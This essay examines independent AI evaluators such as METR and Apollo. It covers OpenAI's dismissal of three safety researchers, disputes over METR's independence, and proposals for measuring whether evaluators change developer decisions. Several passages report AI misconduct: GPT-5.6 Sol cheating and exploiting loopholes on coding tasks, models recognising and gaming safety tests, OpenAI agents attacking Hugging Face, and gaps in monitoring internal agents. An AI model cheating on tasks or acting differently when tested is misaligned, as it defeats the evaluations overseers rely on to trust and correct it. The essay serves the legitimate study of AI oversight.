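Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised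 concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be fired next.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

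Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fired the three safety researchers for leaking secrets or in retaliation. The researchers had spoken publicly before about the dangers of OpenAI's work, and they had an obvious interest in presenting themselves as whistleblowers. OpenAI had an equally obvious interest in describing any retaliation as a response to a breach of trust. It would also have been entitled to fire employees who had leaked secrets, and companies normally keep the details of such dismissals private. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had no access to the investigation.

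The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut off METR. That has not happened so far, and six weeks later OpenAI signed an agreement with METR for further work. Korbak's other worry looks better founded. He had wanted auditors to get employee-level access, and after the November announcement he called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

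Whoever is right, other employees will have noticed that the person whose job was to talk to METR lost that job, and that he says it was because of how he did it. They may now say less to evaluators, even where the rules allow it. A company could reduce this effect by writing down exactly what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone for disclosures within those limits. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but don't expressly protect the employees who talk to them.

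### How independent is METR?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, investigated OpenAI, and now has people inside both companies, so its independence matters a great deal. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and split off in 2023. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and some of its other staff also came from the big developers.

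David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned METR's independence because of its links to staff and investors connected with Anthropic, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports. The blogger SE Gyges made a more detailed case in Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answered the question in the title with a flat no. Gyges has three reasons:

- METR is too close to the people it checks. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.
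- It has too few people for the task.
- It has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor home.

METR has a fairly strong answer to concerns about its financial independence. It takes no funding from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. It relies mainly on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing Anthropic as a subject would not bankrupt it. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that developers have given METR access and tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so its work would become more expensive if a developer withdrew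 them.

The writer Kevin Bass has argued that the donations to METR lead back to Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check the claim, says Bass traced some of METR's support to foundations connected with Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had given a nonprofit a stake of up to 0.8% in Anthropic, which could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz answered that the shares were entirely in their foundation and brought no personal benefit. Even if Bass has traced the money correctly, that would show a possible motive for leniency, not that any donor had influenced a review. METR could answer most of the suspicion by listing the donors that hold shares in the developers it evaluates.

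METR's conduct is better evidence of whether it is independent than its connections are. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey cited in the report had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, among other faults. METR had found in earlier research that answers to such surveys are rarely well calibrated. In November it said that another Anthropic report understated the pace of acceleration. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish either criticism. Still, METR mostly agreed with Anthropic that the immediate danger was low, and people with close ties can disagree more comfortably about the quality of an argument than about whether to stop a product.

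The complaint about staffing is also partly right. Six people can't follow everything in a large company, so they would have to choose what to examine. More money alone won't fix this. If five developers each took six embedded evaluators, and no one worked at two companies at once, the industry would need 30 people. At an assumed $500,000 each, they would cost $15 million a year, well within METR's means. But each of them would have to understand frontier models about as well as the people who build them, and the developers can offer such people far more money.

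Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic would embarrass itself by expelling METR soon after promising lasting access, which gives METR some protection while people are paying attention. That protection is weakest when an evaluator has found something that could delay an important release, because that is when the company most wants the evaluator gone. Only a law or a binding contract with a third party could guarantee access then. But Gyges goes too far in suspecting that embedding METR is an attempt to evade oversight. Without METR's access, the public would not have known that Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration was so close to the threshold.

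### What testers can learn from outside

Outsiders can also test public models without anyone's permission, so developers can't refuse these tests, whereas companies with poor safety grades can decline embedded evaluators. But the tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and OpenAI's agents used a non-public model when they attacked Hugging Face.

Models also sometimes cheat, which can make a test useless for its original purpose. When METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, the model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR wanted to estimate how long a task, in hours of human work, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats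 so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Some models also recognise tests, as Bengio warned. Callahan (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo, METR and Britain's AISI all found signs that GPT-5.6 reasons about being tested. Adding more test questions won't help if the model can recognise them.

Inside access offers a partial remedy, because evaluators can study what a model did in situations that looked less like a test. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with an older model and have the new one respond. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Outsiders who have only the public product lack such conversations. METR can't read customer data at Anthropic, but records of how the company's own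 staff use its models could serve the same purpose.

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI takes a similar approach. It will check whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator who can compare all four is much more likely to notice a model that behaves well only in tests. The last question may become the hardest to answer, because reading a model's written reasoning helps only as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

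### Evidence that evaluators change decisions

Access and honest reports do little good if the company doesn't act on the findings. The evidence that companies do act on them is suggestive but thin. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood researcher had found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models, which it did not do when the testing began. The timing makes it plausible that the evaluators had an effect, but the summer's incidents gave OpenAI good reason to improve its monitoring anyway.

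METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic confirmed within days that it had, though it had already promised an announcement.

Measuring an evaluator's influence requires a record of what the company would have done without the evaluation. Before an evaluator reports, the developer could deposit a sealed statement of its planned release date, its planned safeguards and the known problems it intends to leave unfixed. The statement would go to the independent board committee that the White House accord calls for. After the release, the committee would open it and publish how the company's actions differed from its plans, along with the company's reasons for rejecting any recommendations. OpenAI published such reasons after the outside review of gpt-oss, so disclosing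 them is possible.

Suppose evaluators object to 8 of 20 planned releases. If the developer delays or strengthens 6 of those 8 but only 1 of the other 12, the evaluators have probably influenced its decisions. If it changes 3 of the 8 and 4 of the 12, the objections seem to have little effect. The size of the changes also matters, since a company might rewrite a paragraph of its system card after every objection and never postpone a release.

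This method would miss some of the benefit, because engineers who know that METR can read their records may take more care from the start, leaving the evaluator little to object to. Comparing a developer's practices before and after evaluators arrive could reveal part of that effect, though better tools and new laws could produce the same improvement.

A single decision that set a company back against its competitors would be more persuasive evidence that an evaluator without legal power can restrain a developer than many minor decisions. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model is unsafe for internal use after the company's own staff had approved it, and the company might then stop using the model for two months while a rival caught up. If the company also let the evaluator publish the finding and continued to work with the evaluator afterwards, that would be strong evidence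 of such restraint.
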